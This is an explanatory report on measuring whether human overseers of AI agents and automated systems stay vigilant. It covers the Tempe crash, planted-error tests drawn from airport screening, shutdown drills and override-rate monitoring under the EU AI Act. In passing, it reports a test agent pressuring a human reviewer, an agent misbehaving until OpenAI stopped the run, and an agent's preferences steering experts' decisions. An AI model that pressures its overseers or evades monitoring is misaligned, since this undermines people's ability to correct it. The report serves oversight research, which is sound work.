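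Participants chose the agent's option in 86% of the analytical decisions. They would have matched it half the time by chance, so the effect of the coin flip was 72 percentage points. If nobody chose an option just to defy the agent, the agent's preference determined about 72% of the decisions. In the other 28%, participants would have made the same choice whichever option the agent favored, and half of those choices happened to match the agent's.

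When participants justified their choices afterward, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. KIberblick reports that participants who had always followed the agent were as confident in their recommendation as everyone else.

Despite the low figure of 15%, the other participants may have been aware of the influence. Someone asked to explain why they measured yield per hectare will naturally give a reason about farming, and an argument can be good no matter who thought of it. Herdagdelen and colleagues leave open whether participants were persuaded or merely went along. Either way, a manager who read the explanations would have seen little sign of the agent. In *AI advice and expert judgment* (2026), the blogger Stephen Turner concludes that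 asking people how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture.

Deferring to the agent may have been sensible overall. A Chinese news report on the trial, 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), states that 55% of the analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it. If the two sets of analysts were comparable, the agent was very useful. But avoiding coding errors doesn't give an agent special authority to choose between two defensible ways of measuring productivity. Neither option was wrong, so the trial can't show whether these experts would have stopped a real error.

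Neither trust in AI nor self-rated expertise reliably reduced the agent's influence, according to the same report. This seems to conflict with the earlier finding that people who feel capable defer less. One possible reason is that in 77% of the decisions, the agent stated its preference before the participant had taken a side, whereas a radiologist who rejects an AI's reading usually has their own diagnosis to defend. But even when participants had already taken a side and the agent disagreed, 60% switched. The sample was also only 50 people, and almost all of them followed the agent, which left few differences for the questionnaire to predict.

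The agent was instructed to take sides, which probably made its influence stronger than usual. It is unclear how much stronger, because ordinary agents have preferences too. An agent without those instructions picked the same five options in 91% of test runs. Participants knew the statistical methods but were new to the subject, and nearly a third had at most two years of experience in analysis. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. The effect on the final recommendation was 17 points, which could be due to chance. However, in an unplanned analysis, the four earlier preferences together predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one.

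An organization could get better evidence by having overseers write down their own view before they see the AI's, as Rosbach and colleagues did with pathologists. It could then count how often overseers change their view after seeing the AI's, instead of relying on their memory or candor.

### The Tempe crash

Investigators can sometimes check an overseer's account against detailed recordings. On the evening of March 18, 2018, a test car from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An automated system was driving, and the only person in the car was an operator responsible for watching the road and taking over in an emergency.

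In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reports that the operator told investigators she had put her personal phone in her purse and was using the car's tablet just before the crash. The tablet recorded no interaction at that time, and her video service account was streaming a television show throughout the trip. A camera facing into the car recorded where she looked.

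| Time before impact | Automated system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 23.5 min | Driving on the same stretch of road, one lap earlier | Looks down for 26.5 s |
| 19 min 25 s | Signals that it is disengaging | Takes control 3 s later, then turns the system back on |
| 6 s | Driving at about 44 mph | Looks down |
| 5.6 s | First detects the pedestrian, but classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
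| 1.2 s | Recognizes an emergency but holds back its response for one second | Looking down |
| About 1 s | Still holding back | Looks up |
| 0.2 s | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 s | Gives up control | Starts to steer |

During the 31.5 minutes the car was moving on public roads, the operator spent 34% of the time looking down toward where she had put her phone. In roughly the last three minutes, she looked down 23 times, seven of them for at least three seconds. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond in time to prevent the crash.

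These data measure how the operator monitored the road separately from the crash, so calling her complacent is not circular here. Even an ideal operator would sometimes look at a mirror or the tablet, but no reasonable schedule would leave the road unwatched for 26.5 seconds, during which a car at 45 mph travels a third of a mile. The operator also knew about the hazard, since she told investigators that she routinely encountered pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks.

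The NTSB called the prolonged distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". This is plausible, but people also look at phones in cars they are driving themselves. Comparing her gaze during automated and manual driving would have better tested whether the automation was responsible. The recordings don't suggest that she was reluctant to intervene. She took over within three seconds of an alert earlier in the trip, and she tried to steer away once she saw the pedestrian. She failed to check, as did most of the students in Manzey and colleagues' experiment who followed a wrong diagnosis.

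### What Uber had not checked

Supervisors could watch the inward-facing cameras' recordings at any time but told the NTSB that they rarely did. The company said that managers made random spot-checks, but it could not document how many. It acknowledged that the checks were infrequent and usually followed a report of a violation. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings before the crash.

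The company's other information about her was favorable. She had completed the route 73 times in automated mode without a reprimand, and had received a reward for her professionalism, collaboration and initiative in the last quarter of 2017. The record of the trip would have looked good until the last moments, because it included a prompt takeover. None of this measured whether she watched the road during uneventful stretches, which made up most of the job.

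Between April 2017 and February 2018, the company caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy. Nine received more training and nine lost their jobs. These cases were a warning that the problem existed, but they can't be used to estimate how often operators broke the policy. Managers mostly checked operators whom someone had reported, so they might have missed many other violations, and the operators they checked were more likely than average to have broken the policy.

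The company had also removed a safeguard, the second person in each test car. Until the fall of 2017, one person watched the road and the other took notes. Uber then gave both jobs to the driver because a new tablet had made note-taking easier, and the change also let it run more cars. The second person could have spotted hazards and reminded the driver to watch the road. When testing resumed in December 2018, Uber put two people in each car again and installed cameras that alerted the driver and a supervisor if the driver looked away for several seconds.

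Besides better supervision, the car's factory-fitted emergency braking could also have prevented the death. Uber had disabled it during automated driving because its radar and the radar of Uber's own system could interfere with each other. When Volvo, the manufacturer, simulated the crash with the braking active, the car avoided the collision in 17 of 20 versions of the pedestrian's movements and slowed to under 10 mph in the other three.

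### Generalizing from one crash

The Tempe case shows that an experienced, trained overseer can stop watching an automated system for long periods, that an organization can fail to notice, and that someone can die as a result, but it doesn't show how common this is. Uber's test cars had traveled the route about 50,000 times. One fatal crash in 50,000 trips would be expected if operators looked away a third of the time and a hazard that required them to act arose once in about 17,000 trips, or if they looked away 1% of the time and such a hazard arose once in 500 trips. Telling these possibilities apart would require a random sample of the camera recordings.

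The crash also does not show that the operator's vigilance had declined, because the NTSB published gaze data for only one trip. She might have watched the road closely in her first months and gradually stopped, or she might have started looking at her phone as soon as she was alone in the car. Her longest look away came during the first lap, over 20 minutes before the crash, so even within that trip there is no clear sign of a steady decline.

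Investigations also start from bad outcomes. The 26.5-second glance harmed no one, and without the later crash, probably no one would have watched the recording of it. Successful oversight usually leaves nothing to investigate, although in 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that a human reviewer had resisted a test agent's attempt to pressure them.

### Withdrawing GPT-4o

An organization often decides whether to withdraw an AI system, and it may have its own reasons to hesitate. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it released GPT-5. It reversed the decision within 24 hours after many requests from paying customers, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* (2026). OpenAI restored the model for paying subscribers. Some users had become attached to it, and it had a reputation for trying to please people, according to The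 Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, but other companies could still use it through OpenAI's programming interface.

Users' attachment to GPT-4o may have made OpenAI less willing to withdraw it. Protests changed the company's decision within a day, and it finally retired the model about six months later, when it reported that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day (OpenAI, 2026). User feedback had also shaped the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. If these successors kept some of the warmth that people had missed, they might inspire similar attachment and be just as hard to withdraw.

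Another reading is that OpenAI responded reasonably to its customers. Subscribers had said they needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to another model, and that they preferred GPT-4o's style. Restoring a product for paying customers who had little chance to prepare is ordinary customer service. OpenAI then improved the alternatives, waited for people to switch and gave about two weeks' notice of the final date. It went ahead with the second removal even though it expected the loss to frustrate some users.

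The rival reading fits the public facts at least as well, because OpenAI presented both withdrawals as product decisions, not responses to a danger. In the formula for β*, K included the disruption to users, and L was any harm from keeping the model available. A company that sees little harm in keeping a model should bring it back if customers object strongly. The first reading would be more convincing if OpenAI had concluded that GPT-4o was harming people and restored it anyway.

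The 0.1% figure is also less conclusive than it looks, because it is a share of all users and OpenAI had restored the model only for subscribers. If 5% of users were subscribers, for example, 2% of subscribers were still choosing GPT-4o each day. Those who remained were probably the most attached to the model, so the retirement does show that OpenAI was willing to disappoint some devoted users once there were few of them.

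One reversal cannot show that the company had become less willing to withdraw models. That would require comparing similar decisions over several years, along with each model's popularity and how much harm the company believed the model was doing. A company could make such comparisons easier by writing down, before it releases a model, what evidence of harm would lead it to withdraw the model despite protests. If it later saw that evidence and kept the model available, popularity would be a much more likely explanation.

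## Planted errors and shutdown drills

Uber rarely watched the recordings of its test drivers, so the Tempe operator's long glances away from the road were discovered only after someone had died. A company can look for such lapses earlier by planting errors in overseers' ordinary work and counting how many they stop. Airports have tested X-ray screeners this way for about two decades, and their experience shows what the method can measure and how it goes wrong.

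### How testers plant an error

Suppose a company wants to know whether its developers still stop dangerous commands from a coding agent. The testers first collect realistic examples, ideally from the agent's own past mistakes, and ask several experienced developers to confirm that an overseer should stop each one. They also prepare harmless commands that look just as unusual, to measure the false-alarm rate.

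A program then picks random moments for the test commands to appear. If they always came on Monday morning, developers might learn the pattern, and the results would not apply to a tired developer on Friday afternoon. To prevent real consequences, the program can change only the text of the permission prompt, so that approving it runs a harmless command. Anthropic did this with its 1,053 testers. Faults in finished code need more care because an approved one could reach customers. The people running the test should list every fault they plant and automatically block the release of any code that contains one.

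The program logs the developer's decision, how long it took and whether they opened the details. It then immediately tells them that the command was a test, which saves them from investigating a fake emergency but also reminds them to watch for more tests. To compare hit rates between periods, the testers keep the difficulty of the faults, the planting rate and the mix of times of day constant.

### Fake weapons in real luggage

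The best-documented example is threat image projection. While an airport screener inspects real bags, software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to a small share of the scans, and the screener presses a button if a scan looks suspicious. The system notifies screeners when they catch a planted image, miss one, or raise an alarm on a scan that had none (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005, *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*). The principle is older than airport screening. *One year later*, by Schwaninger and Wales, cites a 1964 discussion of radar monitors and industrial inspectors.

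Under EU rules, X-ray screeners who fall below a minimum hit rate must retrain and pass a test before they screen bags again, according to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022). The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens passengers at American airports, sets a monthly target and retrains screeners who miss it, according to *Aviation Security* (2016), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit agency.

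Published hit rates for planted images are mostly between 80% and 90%. Riz à Porta and colleagues found 88% at the airport they studied. *Performance of X-ray baggage screeners in different work environments* (Latscha, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2024) reports a hit rate of about 87% for screeners working at the checkpoint of one European airport.

*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analyzes the longest record, 1.2 million planted images that 728 screeners saw at one European airport over four years. The airport also ran covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners caught 79% of these items, a lower rate than for planted images, but those who did better on planted images also did better in the covert tests. A screener whose planted-image score was one standard deviation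 above average would catch about 85% of the real items, compared with 79% for an average screener. Planted images are therefore better for comparing screeners than for estimating how many real prohibited items get through.

The average hit rate rose over the four years, whereas erosion would have lowered it. Buser and colleagues could not tell how much of the rise came from real improvement and how much from screeners becoming familiar with the images. Each of the airport's two image libraries had about 1,000 pictures, with every threat item shown from four angles, and the airport replaced at least 10% of the pictures a year. A screener who worked there throughout would have seen around 2,800 planted images, so many items would have come up repeatedly.

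The airport's system also counted only total rejections, which included many bags stopped for ordinary reasons, such as a large bottle of liquid. Without a separate count of false alarms, it is impossible to tell whether the screeners became better at recognizing weapons or more willing to stop a bag.

Latscha and colleagues faced the same problem when they compared screeners' work at the checkpoint with their work in a quiet room elsewhere. The hit rate was about one percentage point higher in the quiet room. Noise at the checkpoint may have made weapons harder to notice, or screeners may have been more willing to stop a bag when they couldn't see the passengers they were delaying.

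### How many planted errors it takes

A hit rate from a few planted errors is mostly noise. If h₁ is the hit rate in the first period and h₂ the rate in the second, the number of planted errors needed in each period is approximately:

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × [h₁(1 − h₁) + h₂(1 − h₂)] / (h₁ − h₂)²

The two constants set the test's error rates. With these values, the test falsely indicates a fall 5% of the time when nothing has changed, and detects a real fall of the stated size 80% of the time.

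The table compares an airport screener with a developer. Screeners at the airport that Buser and colleagues studied saw an average of 345 planted images every six months, or about 57 a month, because the system altered 2.9% of scans. The developer answers 2,000 permission prompts a month, and testers replace 1% of them, so the developer sees 20 planted errors a month.

| Fall in hit rate | Planted errors per period | Time per period for the screener | Time per period for the developer |
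|---|---|---|---|
| 80% to 50% | 29 | 2 weeks | 6 weeks |
| 80% to 60% | 62 | 1 month | 3 months |
| 80% to 70% | 229 | 4 months | 11 months |
| 80% to 75% | 860 | 15 months | 3.6 years |

If the developer went from missing 20% of dangerous commands to missing 40%, the company would need three months of results from before the change and three months from after it to have a good chance of noticing. Detecting a smaller decline would take nearly two years, and by then the agent and the developer's job would probably have changed. If the developer initially caught only 17% of planted errors, as Anthropic's testers did, detecting a fall to 5% would take 81 planted errors before the change and 81 after it.

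Pooling results across a team reveals a decline much faster. Twelve developers would see 240 planted errors a month between them, enough to detect a fall in the team's average catch rate from 80% to 70%. But the average can hide one developer's sharp decline. If one of the twelve dropped from 80% to 20% and the others stayed the same, the average would fall by only five points.

Ranking individuals also takes many planted errors. Buser and colleagues measured reliability, the share of the variation in people's scores that reflects real differences between them instead of chance. If a test has reliability r, a similar test k times as long has a reliability of:

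kr / [1 + (k − 1)r]

On average, 125 planted images gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for a first impression. The recommended minimum is 0.8 when the results affect someone's job, and reaching that took 214 images. The formula gives a reliability of only about 0.5 for one month's 57 images. Unless TSA screeners see far more planted images than that, a monthly target will send some of them to retraining because they were unlucky.

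### Proposals for AI

Mitchell and colleagues propose planting known errors in an AI agent's output. An overseer who missed one would take a break, change tasks or be retrained. The test still works when overseers can't tell that their own judgment has deteriorated. But these responses need different amounts of evidence. If 20 errors are planted each month, a developer who steadily catches 80% of them will miss about four. A ten-minute break after each miss would take little time, but retraining the developer four times a month would be excessive.

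*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) is a report from Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI systems and their monitors. It proposes that companies using AI agents to develop new AI systems plant flaws throughout the agents' work, such as a code change with a hidden backdoor, and measure the share that both the automated monitors and the human reviewers miss. Besides airport screening, it cites the precedent of American clinical laboratories, which must process samples whose results the regulator knows but the laboratory does not.

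Apollo has tested two companies' automated monitors by planting failures in records of agents' work. Pistillo and colleagues write that no one has run, or at least published, a comparable test of the human reviewers behind such monitors. Anthropic's 1,053 testers were approving an agent's commands as its users, not reviewing cases that a monitor had flagged, so they do not fill this gap.

The proposed figure could hide erosion if companies reported it alone. Let M be the share of seeded flaws that the monitors catch, and H the share of the rest that people catch. The share that escapes both is:

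E = (1 − M)(1 − H)

If the monitors catch 90% of flaws and human reviewers catch 80% of the rest, 2% escape. If the monitors improve to 95% while the reviewers' catch rate falls to 60%, 2% still escape. The company would look equally safe even though its reviewers now missed twice as large a share of the flaws that reached them. Reporting the two catch rates separately would show the decline.

A low H could also mean that people never saw the flaws. According to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and people review about 50. Almost everything the monitors miss therefore goes unread. To test the reviewers' judgment, testers would have to add flawed transcripts directly to those people review. People review about 217 transcripts a month, so adding 62 flawed ones in a month would make more than a fifth of their reading fake. If one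 transcript in twenty were planted, reaching 62 would take over five months.

The second proposed measure tests willingness to intervene more directly. It covers major decisions that a company reserves for people, such as whether to deploy a model or shut down a training run. Testers would have an AI agent submit a deliberately flawed proposal and record how often the responsible person overrides it. This is worth testing because experts in Anthropic's farming trial usually adopted whichever option their agent favored. Unlike those experts, people in this test would face a proposal that was actually wrong.

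### Problems with planted errors

Overseers may recognize planted errors as fake. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 airport screeners to rate 600 planted images, and the ratings implied that 34% of such images looked unrealistic. Some showed a gun passing through another object, or lying on top of a small purse where no one would try to hide it. Images placed on loose items in a tray looked unrealistic far more often (65%) than those placed in bags (8%). If screeners caught every unrealistic image, the airport's overall hit rate of 88% would mean they caught only about 82% of the realistic ones. Planting weapons only in bags would make the images more realistic, but screeners might then stop looking carefully at trays.

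A coding agent's planted command can look just as odd, for example if it deletes a database while correcting a spelling mistake. Testers could ask developers outside the test to guess which commands in a sample are fake. If these developers do no better than chance, the overseers probably can't tell either. Testers also need to replace faults that have become familiar, while keeping the difficulty constant. The TSA replaces images that nearly everyone catches with harder ones, which keeps the test useful for training but could make screeners appear to get worse when their performance hasn't changed.

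Tests are hard to keep secret when colleagues run them. In 2015, the TSA hired a contractor to repeat covert tests that local staff had been running at 40 airports. Screeners did worse on the contractor's tests, and TSA officials suspected that the local tests had not stayed secret. At one small airport, officials struggled to find anyone the screeners wouldn't recognize. Managers who are judged on the results also have little reason to make a test hard, so outsiders should run at least some of the tests.

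Planting errors also makes errors more common, which changes how people respond to them. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, gave doctors the same breast X-rays in two settings. The first was an obvious experiment in which half of the cases had cancer, and the second was what the doctors believed to be their normal work, where 1% did. The doctors found cancers in the first setting that they missed in the second. A test with many planted errors may therefore make overseers look more vigilant than they normally are.

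The formula for β* gives an idea of the size of this effect. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous, missing one is 100 times as bad as a needless stop, and the developer has a d′ of 2.90. With the best criterion, the developer would stop 74% of dangerous commands and about 1% of safe ones. If testers replaced another 1% of commands with dangerous ones, and the developer treated real and planted dangers alike, the best criterion would fall, and the developer would stop 93% of dangerous commands and about 8% of safe ones.

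Airports consider this effect a benefit, since screeners who expect weapons should also find more real ones. But the evidence from medicine is less encouraging. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, ran two laboratory experiments on breast screening. Adding planted cases shifted people's criterion but did not convincingly improve their sensitivity compared with having two people read each case. Either way, a company that plants errors should keep the rate constant and should not assume that its overseers would do as well if the tests stopped.

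The extra workload is small if each test ends quickly. Twenty planted prompts among 2,000 add little reading, but if a developer spent ten minutes investigating each of the 16 they caught, the tests would use up nearly three hours a month. Telling developers immediately whether a prompt was planted avoids this. However, Buser and colleagues note that a screener who raises an alarm and learns that the scan contained no planted image may wrongly assume that the bag is safe. Likewise, a developer who rejects a command and learns that it was not a test might approve it on the second attempt.

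Testing people without their knowledge can damage their trust in their employer. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the data to judge performance. They also warn that a measure can lose its value once people work toward it. A developer whose bonus depends on catching planted errors may learn to spot the fakes, or may reject anything unusual. The employer can reduce these problems by telling overseers that tests will happen but not when, as the airport did with its screeners, and by agreeing with them in advance who will see individual results.

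### Why catching a fake does not predict a shutdown

If an overseer shut down every coding agent in a company, hundreds of colleagues could lose a day's work, and the overseer would have to explain the decision, perhaps before anyone knew whether the danger was real. An overseer could therefore catch every planted command for a year and still hesitate to order a shutdown.

When testers plant an error, they protect people from its consequences, but consequences are much of what makes a shutdown difficult. In a simulated shutdown, the overseer knows that nobody will lose work, so a quick decision is weak evidence of how they would act in a real emergency. A live shutdown is a better test but does real damage. As a compromise, testers can pause part of a system for an hour, at a time when the delay is inconvenient but safe. A hospital could do this with software that schedules routine appointments,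 but not with software that watches for heart failure.

### What a shutdown drill would have to measure

In a drill, testers might send the person on duty evidence that a coding agent is copying customer records to an unknown server. That person has the authority to pause all the company's agents. Testers who record only whether the person does so would miss most of the important information.

| Measure | What to record | What besides willingness could change it |
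|---|---|---|
| Decision time | Time from receiving the evidence to ordering the shutdown | Evidence that is harder to interpret |
| Consultation | Whom the overseer contacts, how long they take to reply and what they advise | New rules about who must agree |
| Cost accepted | The loss the overseer expects when giving the order, and the actual loss | A system that more people now depend on |
| Completion | Whether every agent and background task has stopped, according to an independent check | Faults in the controls |

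A real incident shows why the stages need separate timings. Pistillo and colleagues recount that OpenAI's monitoring system flagged an agent's misbehavior within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the run two and a half hours after that, so the last stage took about nine tenths of the total time. Staff may have been reluctant to lose the run, but they may also have been gathering evidence, waiting for permission or working out how to stop it safely. Logging consultation and completion during a drill could distinguish between these explanations.

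Some drills should present alarming evidence with an innocent explanation that the overseer can find by checking, because an organization that praised every shutdown would teach people to shut systems down too readily. Other drills should test how overseers decide under pressure. In an example from Pistillo and colleagues, an incident sets off 5,000 alerts and people can review only 50 a week. Clearing them would take almost two years, so the overseer would have to decide whether to stop the system before anyone had read most of the evidence.

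Drills are too infrequent to give a useful hit rate for one person. Detecting a fall from 80% to 60% takes 62 drills in each period, or more than 15 years' worth at four a year. An organization could instead run one drill with each of 62 overseers, or record how long each step takes, which gives more information than a pass or fail. If the time spent seeking approval doubled from one year to the next while the evidence and the rules stayed the same, the change would be worth investigating after only a few drills.

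Requiring drills does not ensure that anyone learns from them. The TSA required airport staff to run drills with mock bombs at checkpoints, but GAO found that about half of the airports with body scanners reported no results for drills on those machines between March 2011 and February 2013. Nearly 14% of airports also submitted no threat image projection data in fiscal year 2013. The TSA said some of this data was missing because it had turned off the planted images on new X-ray machines with incompatible software.

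## Proposals to monitor override rates

Planted errors and drills take effort to run, and organizations do not always keep the results, as the gaps in the TSA's data show. Keeping a log of approvals and rejections takes almost no effort once the software records them. Researchers and public bodies have therefore proposed using such logs, usually alongside other tests, to detect when overseers stop exercising judgment.

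### What researchers and public bodies propose

Mitchell and colleagues suggest tracking three patterns in how people review an agent's work:

- **Time:** reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or complex work gets no more time than simple work.
- **Overrides:** people disagree with the agent less often as time passes or as its work becomes more complex.
- **Evidence-seeking:** people don't ask for more information when the stakes rise.

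Comparisons between easy and hard cases are more informative than trends over time. Shorter reviews can mean that someone has learned what to look for, as with the students who stopped opening unnecessary readings in Manzey and colleagues' experiment. But a developer who spends four seconds on both a one-line change and a 300-line change is probably not reading the second, however good the agent is. The override pattern is the weakest of the three. Mitchell and colleagues take a falling override rate as a sign of "growing acquiescence rather than improving agent quality", but the rate would also fall if the agent improved.

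The EDPS recommends regular external audits of how far operators depend on a system's decisions. It cites an audit of VioGén, a Spanish algorithm that assesses the risk of domestic violence, which found that police officers followed the algorithm's recommendations in 95% of cases. Like any approval rate, this figure is ambiguous unless we know how often the system was wrong, and the EDPS only questions whether officers who agreed so often were really judging for themselves. The EDPS also suggests "awareness checkpoints", which are short questions or simulated faults that test whether operators are keeping track of what the system is doing.

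Pistillo and colleagues want AI companies to report to governments on human review of their internal agents. They propose measuring the share of planted flaws that people miss, as well as the time from an agent's action to an automated flag, from the flag to human review, and from review to a fix. If a surge of flags lengthens the total time, a government would know that the reviewers are overloaded. Like the drill measurements, these times depend on reviewers' workload and authority as well as their willingness to intervene.

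None of these proposals specifies how large a change should prompt action.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers, the companies that develop high-risk AI systems, to design those systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Providers must also enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias. Article 26 requires deployers, the organizations that use the systems, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor how the system operates and keep the logs under their control for at least six months, which may be too short to reveal a change that takes a year.

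Neither article explicitly requires anyone to measure override rates or how many errors overseers catch. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the duty still goes beyond warning people, because the Act requires effective oversight and a provider that never checks whether its measures work cannot know whether oversight is effective. This reading is reasonable, but a provider could reply that the text requires it only to "enable" awareness.

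Enforcement would be difficult without measurement. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that proving automation bias usually takes many decisions, and rarely just one bad one. They expect courts to rely on experts who examine working conditions, including decision timestamps.

These duties were due to take effect for many systems on August 2, 2026, but an amending law postponed them. The new dates are December 2, 2027 for standalone high-risk systems and August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026). The standalone group includes AI used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to the National Law Review. An ordinary coding agent would generally fall outside this group.

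The amending law, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), left the wording of Articles 14 and 26 unchanged. But it allows the European Commission to limit Article 14 for some AI built into products, where other EU safety law gives at least equal protection. Providers must still have a plan for monitoring their systems after sale, and the Commission must publish guidance with a template by September 2, 2027, according to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*. Both the template and the technical standards that will explain how to comply could include reporting of overseers' hit rates and false-alarm rates. Laux and Ruschemeier want the standards to refer to current research on automation bias.

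### A workable scheme

Suppose a company has twelve developers who each answer 2,000 permission prompts a month. It could monitor their oversight in five steps.

The log should have an entry for every decision, recording the type of action, how much harm it could do, the version of the agent, the decision, how long the prompt stayed open and whether the developer opened the details. It should also count actions that ran without a prompt, because otherwise the figures would leave out developers who turn the prompts off.

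**Adjust for the type of work.** The company calculates the override rate separately for each type of action, then combines the rates using weights that never change:

adjusted rate = w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + …

In the earlier example, the override rate fell from 8% to 2.4% only because the developer saw fewer requests to delete files. Giving deletions and reads a fixed weight of one half each keeps the adjusted rate at 8%.

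To adjust override rates for changes in the agent, a company can keep randomly assigning a few tasks to the old version for several months after a new one arrives. Suppose developers rejected 8% of the old version's actions in January, and in June they reject 5% of the old version's actions and 4% of the new version's. Improvements in the new version can explain the 1-point gap in June. The 3-point fall for the old version must come from the developers, their instructions or their tasks, because that version didn't change. If the old version is no longer available, the company can use stored examples of its work instead.

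**Audit approvals and rejections.** The EDPS recommends checking more of the high-risk cases, which is sensible as long as the company corrects for it afterward. Suppose the developers reject 600 requests in a month, and an audit suggests that half of those were wrong actions. Of the 23,400 they approve, 2,340 are high-stakes and 21,060 routine. Auditors check 200 of each and find 6 errors among the high-stakes approvals (3%) and 2 among the routine ones (1%). The estimated number of missed errors is:

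0.03 × 2,340 + 0.01 × 21,060 ≈ 281

The developers stopped about 300 errors and missed about 281, a hit rate of about 52%. However, two errors in 200 are compatible with a true error rate anywhere from about 0.1% to 3.6%. That uncertainty alone means the hit rate could be anywhere from a quarter to three quarters. One month's audit gives only a rough figure, and the company would have to pool several months to get a more precise one.

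Planting twenty errors a month for each developer gives a more direct measure of the hit rate. The company tracks each developer's results as well as the team's.

A second reviewer can provide another estimate of the first reviewer's hit rate, the share of wrong actions they stop. The EDPS describes a version of the "four-eyes principle" in which two people judge the same case without seeing each other's decision. Suppose the first reviewer stops 40 wrong actions and the second stops 35, with 28 in common. The first reviewer caught 28 of the 35 errors that the second one found, which suggests a hit rate of 80% and a total of about 50 errors. This works only if the reviewers miss errors independently. If they tend to miss the same errors, the estimated hit rate will be too high.

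All of these checks depend on agreement about what counts as an error. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a hiring system that must select women at no less than 80% of the rate for men. If it invites three of ten women and four of ten men, the ratio is 75% and the system fails, but inviting one more woman would have made the rates equal. A reviewer who accepts the result may be careless or may have reasonably judged that the sample is too small. The auditor's employer also matters. The EDPS cites a study of 1,400 professionals in which employees tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness, so an internal auditor might not count an unfair decision as an error.

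### A chart that sounds an alarm

The company still needs a rule for deciding when a run of missed errors is more than chance. It could use a cumulative-sum chart, a tool from industrial quality control that keeps a running total, adding to it with each miss and subtracting with each catch.

To detect a fall in hit rate from 80% to 60%, the chart scores each result by how much likelier it would be after the fall. A miss is twice as likely (40% instead of 20%), and a catch is three quarters as likely (60% instead of 80%). The scores are the logarithms of these ratios:

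miss: ln(0.4 / 0.2) = +0.69

catch: ln(0.6 / 0.8) = −0.29

The total never goes below zero. Without this rule, 50 catches in a row would lower it to about −14, and the developer could then miss 25 errors in a row before the total reached 3.

Here is an invented run with an alarm threshold of 3. The totals use unrounded scores.

| Planted error | Result | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Caught | 0 |
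| 3 | Missed | 0.69 |
| 4 | Caught | 0.41 |
| 5 | Caught | 0.12 |
| 6–7 | Caught | 0 |
| 8 | Missed | 0.69 |
| 9 | Caught | 0.41 |
| 10 | Missed | 1.10 |
| 11 | Missed | 1.79 |
| 12 | Caught | 1.50 |
| 13 | Missed | 2.20 |
| 14 | Caught | 1.91 |
| 15 | Missed | 2.60 |
| 16 | Missed | 3.30 (alarm) |

Three catches cancel out the first miss. From the eighth planted error on, the developer misses six of nine, and the total passes 3.

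A lower threshold detects a decline sooner but produces more false alarms. The table gives approximate averages for developers who each see 20 planted errors a month. The delay is measured from a total of zero.

| Threshold | Delay after a fall to 60% | Time between false alarms at a steady 80% | False alarms a year among twelve developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14 planted errors (3 weeks) | 80 planted errors (4 months) | 36 |
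| 3 | 23 planted errors (5 weeks) | 275 planted errors (14 months) | 10 |
| 4 | 33 planted errors (7 weeks) | 840 planted errors (3.5 years) | 3 |

Raising the threshold from 3 to 4 adds about two weeks to the delay and removes about two thirds of the false alarms. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a developer could let through in those two weeks. A threshold of 4 seems better for an agent that edits a test website, while 3 or even 2 may be better for one that can move customers' money.

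The chart is faster than the earlier comparison of two three-month periods partly because it checks after every result and partly because it assumes the starting hit rate is known. If a developer's usual rate is really 75%, a chart designed for 80% with a threshold of 3 gives a false alarm about every 100 planted errors instead of every 275. A developer should therefore spend several months estimating the starting rate. The chart also takes longer to detect smaller declines, with a fall to 70% taking more than twice as long as a fall to 60%.

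After an alarm, the company should first run another test. With 20 new planted errors, a developer who still catches 80% of errors would miss seven or more only 9% of the time, while one who now catches 60% would do so 75% of the time. If the second test confirms the decline, the company can use the developer's false alarms and review times to work out whether the developer has become more reluctant to intervene, has stopped reading or is facing harder errors.

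### "Healthy" ranges and overriding for show

A simpler rule would require an override rate within a fixed range, such as 5% to 15%, but regulators can't choose the right range unless they know the error prevalence. The overseer described earlier had an override rate that fell to 3.6% because the agent improved, and missed only 4 errors per 1,000 actions. To get back to 5%, they would have to stop 14 more actions per 1,000, and at least 10 of those would be correct. A fixed range can also miss erosion, because the override rate can hold steady if the agent gets worse as the overseer becomes more reluctant to intervene.

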